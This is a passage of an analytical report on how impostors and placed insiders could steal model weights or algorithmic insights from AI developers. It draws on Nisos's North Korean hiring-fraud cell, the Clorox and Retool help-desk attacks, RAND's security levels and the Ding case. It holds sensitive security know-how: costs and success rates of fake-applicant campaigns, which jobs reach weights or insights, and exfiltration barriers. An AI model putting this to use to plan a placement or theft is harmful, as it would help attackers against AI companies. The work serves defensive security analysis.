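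Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) reports that one of the systems that downloaded and ran an infected update was an automated process at OpenAI. The process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT, so that computers can verify they are genuine. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look real. OpenAI said it found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It replaced the certificate and told Mac users to update their apps.

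If the maintainer in the FBI's account did work on Axios, a fake video meeting with someone outside OpenAI led to hostile code running inside the company. The hackers didn't have to impersonate an OpenAI employee or apply for a job there. But OpenAI was one of a great many users of the infected library, which had close to 100 million downloads a week. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the hackers were after OpenAI in particular or got anything of value from it.

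### Asking the help desk for a login

An impersonator can seek insider-level access to a particular company more directly by calling its IT help desk and posing as an employee. Large companies have these desks for employees who forget a password or lose the phone that receives their login codes. The person who answers often has to decide from the voice alone whether the caller is really the employee. If they believe an impersonator, the impersonator gets a working account with all of the employee's access.

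The attack on Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, is unusually well documented because the company quoted the calls in a lawsuit. In August 2023 a criminal phoned the help desk that the outsourcing company Cognizant ran for Clorox and said he couldn't log in because he had no password. Clorox's complaint, filed in California in July 2025, alleges that the agent simply gave him one. Agents also reset the additional login check meant to stop anyone who had only a password. The caller later did the same with the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility and said that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage its cybersecurity.

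The complaint does not allege that the caller used AI, and he would have gained little from it. According to Clorox, the agents never asked him to prove who he was. They also worked for an outside contractor, so they were unlikely to know the employee's voice. A cloned voice helps only if the listener knows the real one or a computer compares the caller's voice with a stored sample.

Retool, an American company whose software helps businesses build internal applications, did say that voice cloning was used in an attack on it that month. After receiving a text message, an employee entered login details on a fake page, then got a call from someone who claimed to be on the company's IT team. Retool said the caller had deepfaked a real colleague's voice and knew the office layout, co-workers' names and the company's internal processes. The employee grew more suspicious as the call went on but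 still read out a login code. The attacker then took over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry.

Retool did not publish a recording or explain how it knew the voice was AI-generated, so the use of AI is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The caller also knew details about the office and its staff, which a voice clone can't supply. Those details may have mattered more than the voice, because they would make almost any caller more believable.

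### What an impostor could get from an AI developer

An attacker who impersonates someone the company trusts can gain an insider's access without being hired. AI developers are vulnerable too, because their staff use the same video-call software and open-source libraries as everyone else. A help-desk agent who resets a senior researcher's login for an impersonator might give them access to more than a fraudulent new hire, such as KnowBe4's fake engineer, could reach for months.

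How useful impersonation is to an attacker depends on what they want to steal. It works well for payments because one person can complete a payment in minutes and the money is hard to get back. Some algorithmic insights can also be handed over quickly and are hard to recover. Someone posing as a research director could ask a team member to summarize an unpublished method, and a truthful answer would disclose it. Model weights are too large to send in reply to a message, so the impostor would need an account with access to them and enough time to copy them.

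None of these cases involves the theft of an AI developer's weights or methods. That is only mildly reassuring, because such theft is harder to notice than financial fraud, which victims discover when the money is missing. A researcher who sent a document to someone impersonating a colleague would still have the document and might never find out.

A stolen login also has limits that a job doesn't. The real employee is still using the account and may notice unusual activity. The thief can read files but can't sit in on meetings or ask a colleague why an experiment failed. Much of a research team's know-how is never written down, and a placed insider is far better able to learn it.

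Groups much weaker than an intelligence service can already carry out this kind of impersonation. North Korea runs FaceStealer, but the $129 million indictment names three men, and the Clorox caller apparently needed only a telephone. In RAND's terms, the last two would be criminal operations, not state ones. AI may make such attacks more convincing and more frequent, but there is little evidence that they depend on it. The Arup fraud certainly used AI, but it also relied on an employee who didn't ask questions.

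This does not show that the same groups can now place an insider. The Arup fraud succeeded because the fake finance chief spoke and then left without taking questions. A new hire at an AI developer has to answer questions from the first interview onwards, and on every working day after being hired.

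## Whether AI lowers the cost of placing an insider

The case that AI has opened the insider route to weaker groups rests on three premises, and all of them have to hold:

1. AI cuts the labour and skill that each placement takes.
2. Groups without a state behind them can make the same savings.
3. A job won this way leads to model weights or to important algorithmic insights.

Whether an insider can steal anything valuable depends on what AI developers let new employees access. The rest of the argument is about cost, which can be roughly estimated from the records of one North Korean cell.

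### The cell that Nisos watched

In mid-2025 a suspicious candidate applied to Nisos, a fraud investigation firm, for a remote job as an AI architect. Nisos worked with law enforcement and used the candidate as an unwitting source for several months, which let it observe the whole cell.

Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* attributes the cell to North Korea with high confidence and covers its work from December 2024 to September 2025. Up to 22 operatives ran one to four personas each. Team leads, a manager and an administrator supervised them and tracked their results on an online dashboard. The operatives gave references for one another's personas and paid American facilitators, whom they called "natives". If an operative didn't do a job himself or herself, an outsider called a "bidder" did it.

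The totals come from Nisos (2026), the press release that announced the research. The last column and the labour figures follow from them by simple division. (A person-month is one person's work for one month.)

| | Whole cell | Per operative | Per job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 | About 2,200 |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 | About 285 |
| Offers | 76 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Labour over ten months | 220 person-months | 10 months | 2.9 person-months |

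Nisos describes the period as roughly nine months, which would bring the labour down to 2.6 person-months per offer.

About 13% of the cell's applications led to an interview, but only one interview in 285 led to an offer. Some of the interviews were probably later rounds with the same employer, so fewer employers rejected the cell than this ratio suggests. Still, the candidates clearly struggled to get offers, even with a chatbot helping them during interviews.

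Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*, a blog post about the same research, reports that 0.35% of applications led to an offer, but that figure is the share of interviews that did. Only about 0.05% of applications led to an offer, so the post overstates an application's chance of success by a factor of nearly eight.

### How far to trust the figure

The estimate of 2.9 person-months could be too low or too high. It leaves out the time of the managers, the natives and the bidders, and whatever time North Korea spent training the operatives. But it includes time the operatives spent doing jobs they already had, which isn't part of the work of getting hired. Nisos also says "up to" 22 operatives, so there may have been fewer for some of the period.

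The counts probably come from the cell's own dashboard, and operatives whose managers watch the numbers have a reason to inflate them. An average of 984 interviews per operative in ten months is more than four every working day, which is a lot, but possible if many were short calls with recruiters. The whole account is also a reconstruction by one company, Nisos, which sells services that protect employers against this kind of fraud.

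The more important limit is that the offers came from any employer that would make one. Technology companies were 42.6% of the organisations that made offers, followed by consulting, healthcare and financial firms. If each organisation made one offer, about 32 of the 76 offers came from technology companies. Dividing all of the cell's labour among those 32 raises the labour per offer to nearly seven person-months, which is too high because much of the effort went into other applications. The employers ranged from small app developers to some of the largest companies in the United States. The cell also avoided cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have exposed it. Its success rate therefore partly reflects its choice of easier targets, which isn't an option for a group targeting one particular company.

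Nor is an offer the same as a job. Some offers presumably fell through during the background check or before the first day.

### How much of the saving comes from AI

The cell used AI to write CVs that matched each job advertisement, suggest answers during interviews and train operatives' accents. No similar cell working without AI is available for comparison, so the figures show what an offer cost in 2025 but not how much AI had reduced that cost.

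If a tailored application takes 15 minutes by hand and two minutes with AI, AI would save about 475 hours over 2,200 applications, or three person-months. Without it, each offer would have taken nearly six person-months instead of 2.9. These timings are guesses, but they suggest that AI might have halved the labour.

AI could easily have saved less than that. A cell without AI would have sent fewer than 2,200 tailored applications for every offer and chosen them more carefully, or paid freelancers to send them, as other North Korean workers do. The Beijing team whose accounts GitLab found had its highest earnings in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. AI also saves almost none of the time spent in interviews, since somebody still has to sit through each one.

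Part of the saving may be lost. When applications take almost no effort to write, everybody sends more of them, and each one is less likely to be read. Gerut (2026), in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*, reports a finding by the start-up Endorsed that points to such a flood. The figure comes from a vendor and counts applications, not people. At the rate of the Nisos cell, 1,000 operatives would send about 7.6 million applications in ten months, so a small workforce could account for a very large share of all applications. This is good evidence that applying has become easier, but little evidence about whether getting hired has.

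AI may have reduced the skill needed to place an insider more than the time it takes. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that in September 2026 the security company Huntress found North Korean applicants using AI tools to help them apply for jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing. If a chatbot lets a programmer pass as a marketing specialist, a sponsor no longer has to train a specialist. But applicants would also move into these fields if technology companies had become harder to fool, and the finding doesn't show whether any of them were hired.

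AI has probably cut the labour needed to get each job offer, perhaps by half, and it has let less skilled people attempt jobs they couldn't otherwise do. Nobody has measured either effect.

### What the labour would buy each class of attacker

RAND's attacker classes roughly indicate who could commit 2.9 person-months. In the table below, "several weeks" counts as one to two months and "several months" as three to six.

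| Operation | Available labour | Offers at the cell's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| OC2: one professional for several weeks | 1–2 person-months | Less than one |
| OC3: ten professionals for several months | 30–60 person-months | 10–20 |
| The Nisos cell | 220 person-months | 76 |
| OC4: 100 professionals for a year | 1,200 person-months | About 410 |

The result is similar when measured in money. North Korean workers abroad reportedly earn about $10,000 a month, so the 2.9 person-months spent looking for work per offer cost their managers about $29,000 in lost income. An OC3 budget of $1 million would pay for more than 30 offers.

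A group the size of a criminal syndicate could therefore get somebody a remote job at some American company. It could do so even if each offer took six person-months of work, so it doesn't need the labour that AI saves. But AI might make this possible for smaller actors. An individual working for several weeks puts in less labour than an offer takes on average, but halving the labour per offer again would make the two roughly equal. AI agents that fill in applications by themselves could plausibly achieve that.

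An average is a less reliable guide to a small group's results than to a large one's, though. If each interview independently has a one in 285 chance of producing an offer, somebody who does 285 interviews has only a 63% chance of getting at least one. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 850 interviews, or nearly nine person-months. The Nisos cell could ignore this because one operative's good luck offset another's bad luck, but a lone attacker could spend half a year interviewing without getting an offer.

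The 2.9 person-months are the work needed to get one more offer when an organisation, like the cell, already has trained people, working methods and a supply of helpers. A new group would also have to acquire these to get its first offer.

### RAND's scores for candidate placement

RAND asked its experts in 2024 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method of stealing model weights. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds another 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80%. RAND gave these scores to candidate placement and two alternatives:

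| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

According to these scores, a criminal syndicate is no more likely to succeed with candidate placement than with an armed break-in, since both score 1. A standard operation by a leading state succeeds about half the time.

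This seems to conflict with the estimate that an OC3 group could win 10 to 20 job offers, but RAND scored a harder task. Its scores are for a single operation against a single company, so a group can't make up for rejections by applying elsewhere. The attack also counts as successful only if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, which most remote programming jobs would not do. Other assumptions raise the scores, since the hypothetical victim is an average technology company with only basic defences and each score reflects the most capable group in its class.

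The cell's figures show how much the restriction to one company matters. If the target treated every application as the cell's average employer did, and never noticed that they all came from the same group, the group would have to send about 490 applications and sit about 64 interviews for a 20% chance of one offer. Any recruiter would notice a campaign of that size. A group with only one target would prepare each application far more carefully than the cell did, but an AI developer is also likely to be much more selective than the cell's average employer. There is no published figure for how often a carefully prepared false applicant gets a job at an AI developer.

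For OC3's score to rise to 2, a group of about ten people would need a better than one-in-five chance of placing somebody in a job that helps it steal weights. That would move the defences against candidate placement from SL4 to SL3, where companies would need them much sooner. RAND generally assigns the defences against a method to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1. Some of the defences against candidate placement would overlap with what SL3 already requires, because SL3 has to protect against insiders in general.

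RAND didn't expect the score to change soon. It marked social engineering among the methods whose nature "could change very rapidly", but not candidate placement. That judgement deserves only moderate weight, because the experts gave their views before most of the evidence on how North Korean workers use chatbots came out, and the scores are a rough centre of widely varying opinions. Across all methods, though, the experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states.

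In the 2026 sequel, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts consider human intelligence threats highly feasible for attackers of every class, even amateurs. This doesn't show that experts now think an amateur could place an insider. The study is about algorithmic insights, which people can give away in conversation, and the category includes such simple methods as getting a researcher to talk or approaching a former employee. The sequel still describes placing a candidate as something that a "capable adversary" does.

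### What a group without a state would still have to pay for

AI helps with the parts of a placement that consist of producing text or code. The other parts cost about what they did before.

| What the group needs | Effect of AI | What North Korean workers pay or risk |
|---|---|---|
| CVs, letters and profiles | Removes most of the labour | Wages of hired applicants, where they use them |
| Interview answers and spoken English | Helps, but somebody still has to talk | $500–2,700 a month for an Iranian proxy |
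| Routine code | Removes much of the labour | A share of the salary for a hired programmer |
| Identity details and accounts | Helps only with altering photographs | $20–200 per item |
| Somebody to take a drug test | None | $300 |
| Somebody to pose as the employee | None | About half the salary |
| A way to receive the wages | None | Fees to brokers and account holders |
| Somebody within reach of the police | None | Up to nine years in prison so far |

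Identity details are cheap enough that even an OC1 attacker could buy several, but paying a person to cooperate is expensive. In the court cases, helpers who only hosted laptops received 6–14% of the workers' earnings, but Nisos found that a native who poses as the employee gets about half. At the salaries Nisos observed, $55,000 to $230,000, that is $27,500 to $115,000 a year.

Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* concludes that Western collaborators, some of them unwitting, let North Korean workers get further into an organisation and stay there longer. In Rubrik (2026), a blog post by a data security company, the chief executive of Nisos describes "hundreds of Americans who are happy to help them". The cell looked for helpers on ordinary websites. A criminal gang could recruit in the same places, and would have the advantage of not asking anyone to break sanctions on North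 Korea. But every helper is a possible witness, and a gang leader in Arizona is easier to arrest on a helper's evidence than the sponsor of a North Korean cell.

Running the operation takes management too. Flare found timesheets on which workers recorded their job applications, and training slides on how to get hired. None of this requires a government. The Nisos cell coordinated through a chat service popular with gamers and a commercial web platform, which any competent small business could have set up.

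A private group would find it hard to copy North Korea's control over its workers, who give up most of what they earn, in some cases under the watch of security officers. A gang member who gets a job paying $150,000 has good reason to keep the salary and the job rather than risk prison for a theft that mainly benefits someone else. AI makes this problem slightly worse for the group, because the tools that help a weak programmer get a well-paid job also help them keep it.

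### Evidence of groups other than North Korea

The best-documented cases of people hired under fabricated identities come from North Korea's scheme. Policy discussion also focuses on North Korea. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for research on securing AI, attributes deceptive remote hiring to "nation-state actors" and gives a North Korean example. Its other insider case is a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

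Some of this concentration probably comes from how investigators identify the culprits. Nisos attributes the cell it describes to North Korea largely because the methods match earlier cases: the same kinds of remote-access equipment, laptops sent to addresses that don't match the CV, and personas that vouch for one another. It also counts the cell's focus on wages as evidence, but a criminal gang that copied these methods to collect salaries would look much the same. Endorsed's count has a similar weakness, because an application can fit a "North Korean fraud pattern" without coming from a North Korean. The North Korean totals may therefore include private groups, but the published figures don't show how many.

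There is better evidence that private individuals can do each part of the work. Facilitators, proxy interviewees, identity sellers and hired programmers all work for money, and most of those in the court cases held no government position. The job seekers who admitted interview fraud in the Gartner survey presumably mostly just wanted a job. This evidence shows that people can deceive an interviewer without a government's help, but not that a hostile group has organised such people to steal from an employer.

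Criminals also have less need to place an insider. RAND gives an OC3 group a 60–80% chance of success with bribery, against at most 20% with placement, and rates social engineering higher still. The man who allegedly persuaded a help desk to reset Clorox employees' logins did not have to get a job at the company. Even if placement is cheaper than it used to be, criminals would have reason to choose it only if it became cheaper or more reliable than these other methods. AI also makes deception by phone and email easier, so the gap may not be narrowing.

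### Whether AI helps weaker groups or mainly North Korea

A believer in the wider threat could reply that North Korea is the wrong model for a thief because most of its extra costs are specific to its situation. Its workers need stolen identities because no American company may knowingly employ them, laptop farms because they live abroad, and brokers to get their wages home. A group with a willing member who lives in the target's country needs none of this. That person can apply under their own name, with a genuine address and bank account, and pass an identity check honestly. Such a group used to lack the necessary skill, which AI now supplies.

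The same reply applies to a group that does need a facilitator. North Korea wants the wages, so giving half of them to a native is a serious loss. A group that wants a document can let the native keep the entire salary, so the target company pays for most of the operation. Such a group also needs only one job offer, not 76. As AI agents improve, the person in the job needs to understand less of the work.

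The rival view is that AI expands a programme that only a state could have built. The Nisos cell could sustain 284 failed interviews for each offer because it had 22 people, a steady income from earlier jobs and sponsors whom the FBI couldn't arrest. AI is most useful to an organisation like that because it multiplies the number of attempts. A small group trying to enter one company gets few attempts, and the cell's record suggests that AI doesn't make any single attempt very likely to succeed.

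For ordinary remote jobs, the first view is more convincing. The labour is within an OC3 group's means, the other services are for sale, and none of the cell's methods required a state. For a specific job at a specific company, the evidence favours the rival view, because the only published success rates come from people who took any job they could get. Those rates don't justify raising RAND's score for OC3 above 1.

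That conclusion is weakest for a local applicant who uses a real name. The cell's success rate is very little help in predicting how such a person would do, because they have no accent to explain, are not using someone else's face and have no reason to avoid a meeting. If AI has made it possible for a smaller group to place a candidate, it has most likely done so in this case, where the group already has a loyal member with some technical ability and needs AI only to make that member look like a stronger engineer.

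## What a false hire could reach at an AI developer

Most people at an AI developer never need access to the model weights, so a group could get someone hired there and still be far from able to steal them. Algorithmic insights are more exposed, because staff have to discuss them to do their work.

### Four kinds of job

Since mid-2023, Okta has seen a marked rise in interviews between North Korean workers and companies that develop AI or build it into their products. Okta thinks the workers are probably just following the growth in vacancies. The jobs they could get at an AI developer differ greatly in what they give access to. The entries in the table are estimates based on how such jobs usually work, and access will vary between companies.

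| Job | What the person could see | What they could copy | What they could alter | Chance of getting it without meeting anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote contractor | Code and documents for one project, and the related chat channels | Anything that appears on their screen | Code they submit, if a reviewer accepts it | High |
| Employee of a supplier | Whatever the developer entrusts to the supplier | The same, perhaps for several customers | The product or service the developer relies on | High |
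| Ordinary engineer | Much of the company's code, documentation and internal discussion | Code and documents, but probably not weights | Software that colleagues and customers use | Moderate |
| Researcher with access to weights | Unpublished methods and results | Methods easily, weights only by getting past further barriers | Experiments, training data and possibly the model | Low |

North Korean workers already succeed in getting remote contract work. Okta considers the most exposed employers to be technology companies that hire remote staff, often temporarily. It also notes that software developers often receive broad access on their first day. But a contractor who builds a customer support page for an AI developer has little need for access to its research. When KnowBe4 caught its false engineer, he could use only a few basic systems. If an AI developer limits new hires' access in the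 same way, a false hire can steal little in the first days.

Suppliers are easier to overlook. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list suppliers that may handle an AI developer's secrets, including cloud providers, providers of its chat and document tools, security firms whose products can read its code, and outside consultants. Large outsourcing firms constantly recruit for remote contract work, and Okta says they appear often in its data on job interviews linked to North Korea. Their staff may work inside several clients' systems at once. Because the supplier does the hiring, an AI developer may have people on its network whom nobody there has met, even if it insists on meeting all its own recruits.

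RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral AI. The weights leaked through outsiders with whom the companies had already shared them, so a thief didn't need a job at either developer to get them.

An ordinary engineer can see far more than most contractors, and the company's own AI tools may reveal still more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal parts of it to someone who isn't allowed to open them. The engineer might not have to attack anything, since an ordinary question could produce a suggestion based on a colleague's secret project. Security staff at leading AI companies told the researchers that this worries them.

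The researcher's job is the most valuable and, because the field is small, the hardest to get under a false identity. But a patient group could place someone as an ordinary engineer and wait for a transfer into research. Colleagues who by then knew the person's work might recommend them. This approach would suit an intelligence service better than a criminal gang, which would struggle to keep its member loyal for that long.

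### What stands between a job and the weights

RAND recommends several barriers around the weights at SL3, the lowest level designed with insiders in mind, and adds to them at SL4.

| Barrier | SL3 | Added at SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A central, restricted store on dedicated devices | Isolated storage with fewer connections |
| Use of the weights | Only through software that makes copying difficult | Specialised hardware for all external connections |
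| Approval | More than one person for sensitive access | Enforced time for review |
| Data leaving | People and software watch for unusual activity | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| Staff | A programme to detect insider threats | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four |

The restricted software is probably the most important barrier for someone who already has a research job. It lets researchers test a model without being able to copy its weights. They send a request to a program that runs next to the weights, and the program returns the result. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights.

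RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. If a company of 3,000 people authorised only 30 of them, or 1%, a group trying to steal the weights would have to get its person hired or promoted into one of those jobs, which rarely become vacant. The disagreement matters less when well-designed software lets more people use the weights without being able to take them.

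Requiring a second person's approval makes the weights difficult to copy in secret. It works less well against someone with a believable reason for the request, because people tend to approve requests from colleagues they trust, and a placed insider has had time to earn that trust. A group could also place two people who approve each other's requests. Some North Korean workers have brought others into a company after getting a job there, so the second placement may be easier than the first.

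Limits on the rate of outgoing data make model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the company allows only one megabyte a second to leave the system, copying them would take about 12 days. At ten kilobytes a second it would take more than three years, but a 2,000-word description of a training method would still get out in just over a second. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt work.

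Cloud providers pose a separate problem because their staff run the machines that hold the weights. For SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a processor is using it, so the machine's operator can't simply read it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a promising next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use with large models.

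A company may have only some of the security that RAND's levels call for. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. It said that access to the weights required authorisation from two people and that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. But Anthropic had revised its policy that month so that the new standard did not have to cover insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic therefore did not commit to stopping such insiders, though the measures would still hinder them.

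At a company that meets SL3, a false hire in a routine job would have to carry out a second attack to get the weights. They would start ahead of an outside hacker, with a company laptop, a login and some knowledge of the network, but would still have to defeat two independent layers of security while the company watched for unusual behaviour. A company at SL2 keeps its weights on servers and logs access to them, but doesn't plan for insiders. The same person would have a much better chance there, especially if they could obtain a researcher's login.

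### Why insights are easier to take

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone could have given away the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a phone call or at a party. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so a company can't assume that its most important secrets will be the hardest to steal.

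RAND published their study in July 2026. It draws on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed separately. The researchers identified 44 ways of stealing insights, of which 38 came from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones include getting someone to reveal a secret in conversation, learning it from a former employee, and reading it off a screen.

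The experts consistently treated human intelligence (obtaining secrets through people) as the highest-priority threat. This category includes candidate placement, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put most emphasis on employees who accidentally say too much at conferences or social events. The ranking is therefore good evidence that insights leak through people, but weaker evidence that placed insiders are a leading cause.

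The panel was also small, and most of its members worked in security. Only three had expertise in human intelligence attacks, and one in AI research. For each method, the experts answered yes or no when asked if a given class of attacker could use it, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point score. A high score therefore means many experts thought an attack was feasible. It doesn't measure the attack's chance of success, so readers can't compare these scores directly with the percentages in RAND's 2024 report.

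A false hire's opportunities come mostly from ordinary work, such as attending a meeting about a failed experiment, reading a design document, or seeing a diagram while a colleague shares a screen. In a 2016 experiment that the RAND researchers cite, testers tried to obtain sensitive information by looking at screens and desks in 46 companies across eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The testers were in the offices, so the figure doesn't apply directly to remote staff. But a remote worker sees colleagues' screens in video meetings and can record them without anyone noticing, and most of North Korea's workers already record their screens.

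The thief doesn't necessarily have to understand what they record. A weak engineer who relies on a language model might not recognise an important result, but could pass a recording to someone who would. Knowing what to ask would still help. A specialist could also save a rival months of work by explaining which of the company's approaches had failed and why, which someone faking competence is unlikely to be able to do.

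Even so, the person has to be in the right meeting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups of people who each know only part, as the main defence. It becomes stricter at each of their security levels for insights:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it, but the arrangement is informal.
- At level 3, the company names its compartments, keeps lists of who belongs to each and monitors information that moves between them. It also bans personal devices from AI research and screens new staff.
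- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and particularly sensitive insights require two people to be present or to give access. Staff can work remotely only from approved locations.
- At level 5, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Remote work on insights ends, and researchers may have to live on site.

The researchers consider what happens if a state places an employee at the company. At level 4, that person should be able to reach only one area of research, but the company may still fail to detect them and will still lose whatever their team knows. Level 5 addresses the problem more directly through stricter staff vetting, though the researchers call that imperfect too.

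These restrictions disrupt AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different teams. The experts disagreed about whether the protection justified the disruption, though even supporters of strong security accepted that the disruption was substantial. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A planted engineer would then find the weights very hard to reach but might learn a good deal from conversations at work.

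*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, recounts that an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. An employee with access to the same discussions could have read those details without breaking in.

The value of such access depends partly on timing. Some insights lose their advantage within weeks because other researchers discover them independently or find something better, while others stay valuable for years. A group that takes months to place someone therefore can't plan on stealing one particular technique it has heard about. It would do better to place someone where they will regularly see new ideas, which again favours sponsors who can wait.

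### The Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee involved no false identity. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he began taking confidential information three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The material included designs for Google's chips and described the hardware and software that its data centres used to train large AI models.

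Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) refers to hundreds of stolen documents, and the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to thousands of pages. Much of the material was know-how about computing infrastructure. Some of it may count as algorithmic insights, which the RAND researchers define to include design know-how that makes AI systems more efficient. The researchers also cite the case as an example of the risk from former employees. None of these accounts mentions model weights.

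In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood. He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

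The ruling no longer supports calling Ding a Chinese spy, as policy papers sometimes do. Like Hanjuan Jin at Motorola, he seems to have been a genuine employee who began stealing years after he joined, rather than an insider planted from the start.

His case is still useful evidence of what an insider can reach. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If somebody that disorganised could take thousands of pages from one of the world's largest technology companies, a careful thief in the same job could probably have done the same. The thefts began around 2022, and Google may have tightened its controls since then.

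Ding's sentence also matters to a group whose member could apply under their own name. Matthew Knoot got 18 months for running a small laptop farm, longer than Ding got for stealing AI trade secrets. A local recruit who followed the news might reasonably conclude that the risk was smaller than it had seemed, although one lenient sentence doesn't set a rule and each trade secret count carried a maximum of ten years.

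### False hires at AI companies

At least one AI company has described hiring a suspected North Korean. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* quotes the chief operating officer of an unnamed San Francisco AI start-up, where four employees had each interviewed the applicant by video. The company didn't record the calls, and only later realised that several people had appeared as the same candidate.

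The day after the new hire started, a security alert linked his internet connection to a known laptop farm in New Mexico, and the company dismissed him that day. A man in Texas then called to ask why he had received a welcome package, and the company learned that the applicant had stolen the man's identity. The article mentions no theft from the company, and the worker would have had little time to steal anything in one day. It also does not say whether the start-up trained its own models, so there may have been no valuable weights to steal.

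The closest known case of a false hire stealing AI-related secrets is the Wang case, in which someone in the North Korean scheme stole export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI. The Justice Department doesn't report that the contractor lost any model weights.

No publicly known case links a person with a fabricated identity to the theft of an AI developer's weights, or of an important algorithmic insight from a leading developer. This is some evidence that such thefts are uncommon, but companies have good reasons to keep quiet about them.

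Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that few companies will discuss North Korean hires, which experts attribute to embarrassment, fear for their reputation and uncertainty about the law. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant said in 2025 that nearly every Fortune 500 company had unknowingly hired at least one of these workers. Mandiant sells help with such incidents, so his estimate may be too high. But if even half of the Fortune 500 had hired one, that would be about 250 companies, and only a small number of large companies have come forward.

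The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Suppose false hires had stolen weights or important insights from AI developers ten times, and each theft had a 1% chance of becoming public. There would be a 90% chance that none had become public. If each theft had a 10% chance, that figure would still be 35%. Stolen weights might be more likely to become public knowledge than an ordinary false hire, since a thief might publish or sell them. Stolen insights might be less likely to, because a rival that suddenly improves its models could have had the idea itself.

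Prosecutions also give a distorted picture of who steals, because genuine employees who turn to theft are much more likely to be prosecuted than people who had a false identity from the start. Ding lived in the United States under his own name, so the authorities could identify, arrest and try him. A worker in China who used a stolen American identity would probably never appear in court, and the employer might know only the name of the person whose identity was stolen.

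## Checking who has been hired

Most employers who end up with a false hire did check the person's identity. But an identity check can address three different questions, and employers easily mistake a good answer to one of them for an answer to all three:

- Is this document genuine?
- Does it belong to the person who presented it?
- Is that person the one who will do the work?

Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man, let North Korean workers use his identity to get 13 different jobs (Gerut, 2025, *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys have funneled up to $1 billion into the country's nuclear programme*). Examining his driving licence would not have shown employers that somebody else was doing the work, because the licence was genuine and belonged to him.

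The table shows what each of the main checks can establish.

| Check | Is the document genuine? | Does it belong to the applicant? | Will the applicant do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | Shows only that the details match real records | No | No |
| Inspecting the document | Yes, unless the forgery is good | No | No |
| Live face scan compared with the document | No | Yes, if the photograph is authentic | No |
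| References | No | Only if the referee sees the applicant | No |
| Meeting in person | Only if somebody inspects the original | Yes, with a genuine document | Only if the employer later checks for the same face |
| Collecting the laptop in person | Only if somebody inspects the original | Yes, with a genuine document | No |
| Monitoring the laptop | No | No | Often, but only after the person has started |

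### Records and documents

A background check doesn't match the records it searches to a face, so a stolen identity with a clean record passes, as one did at KnowBe4. The FBI (2025) says facilitators also help the workers buy background-check programs, presumably to see what an employer will find before they use an identity.

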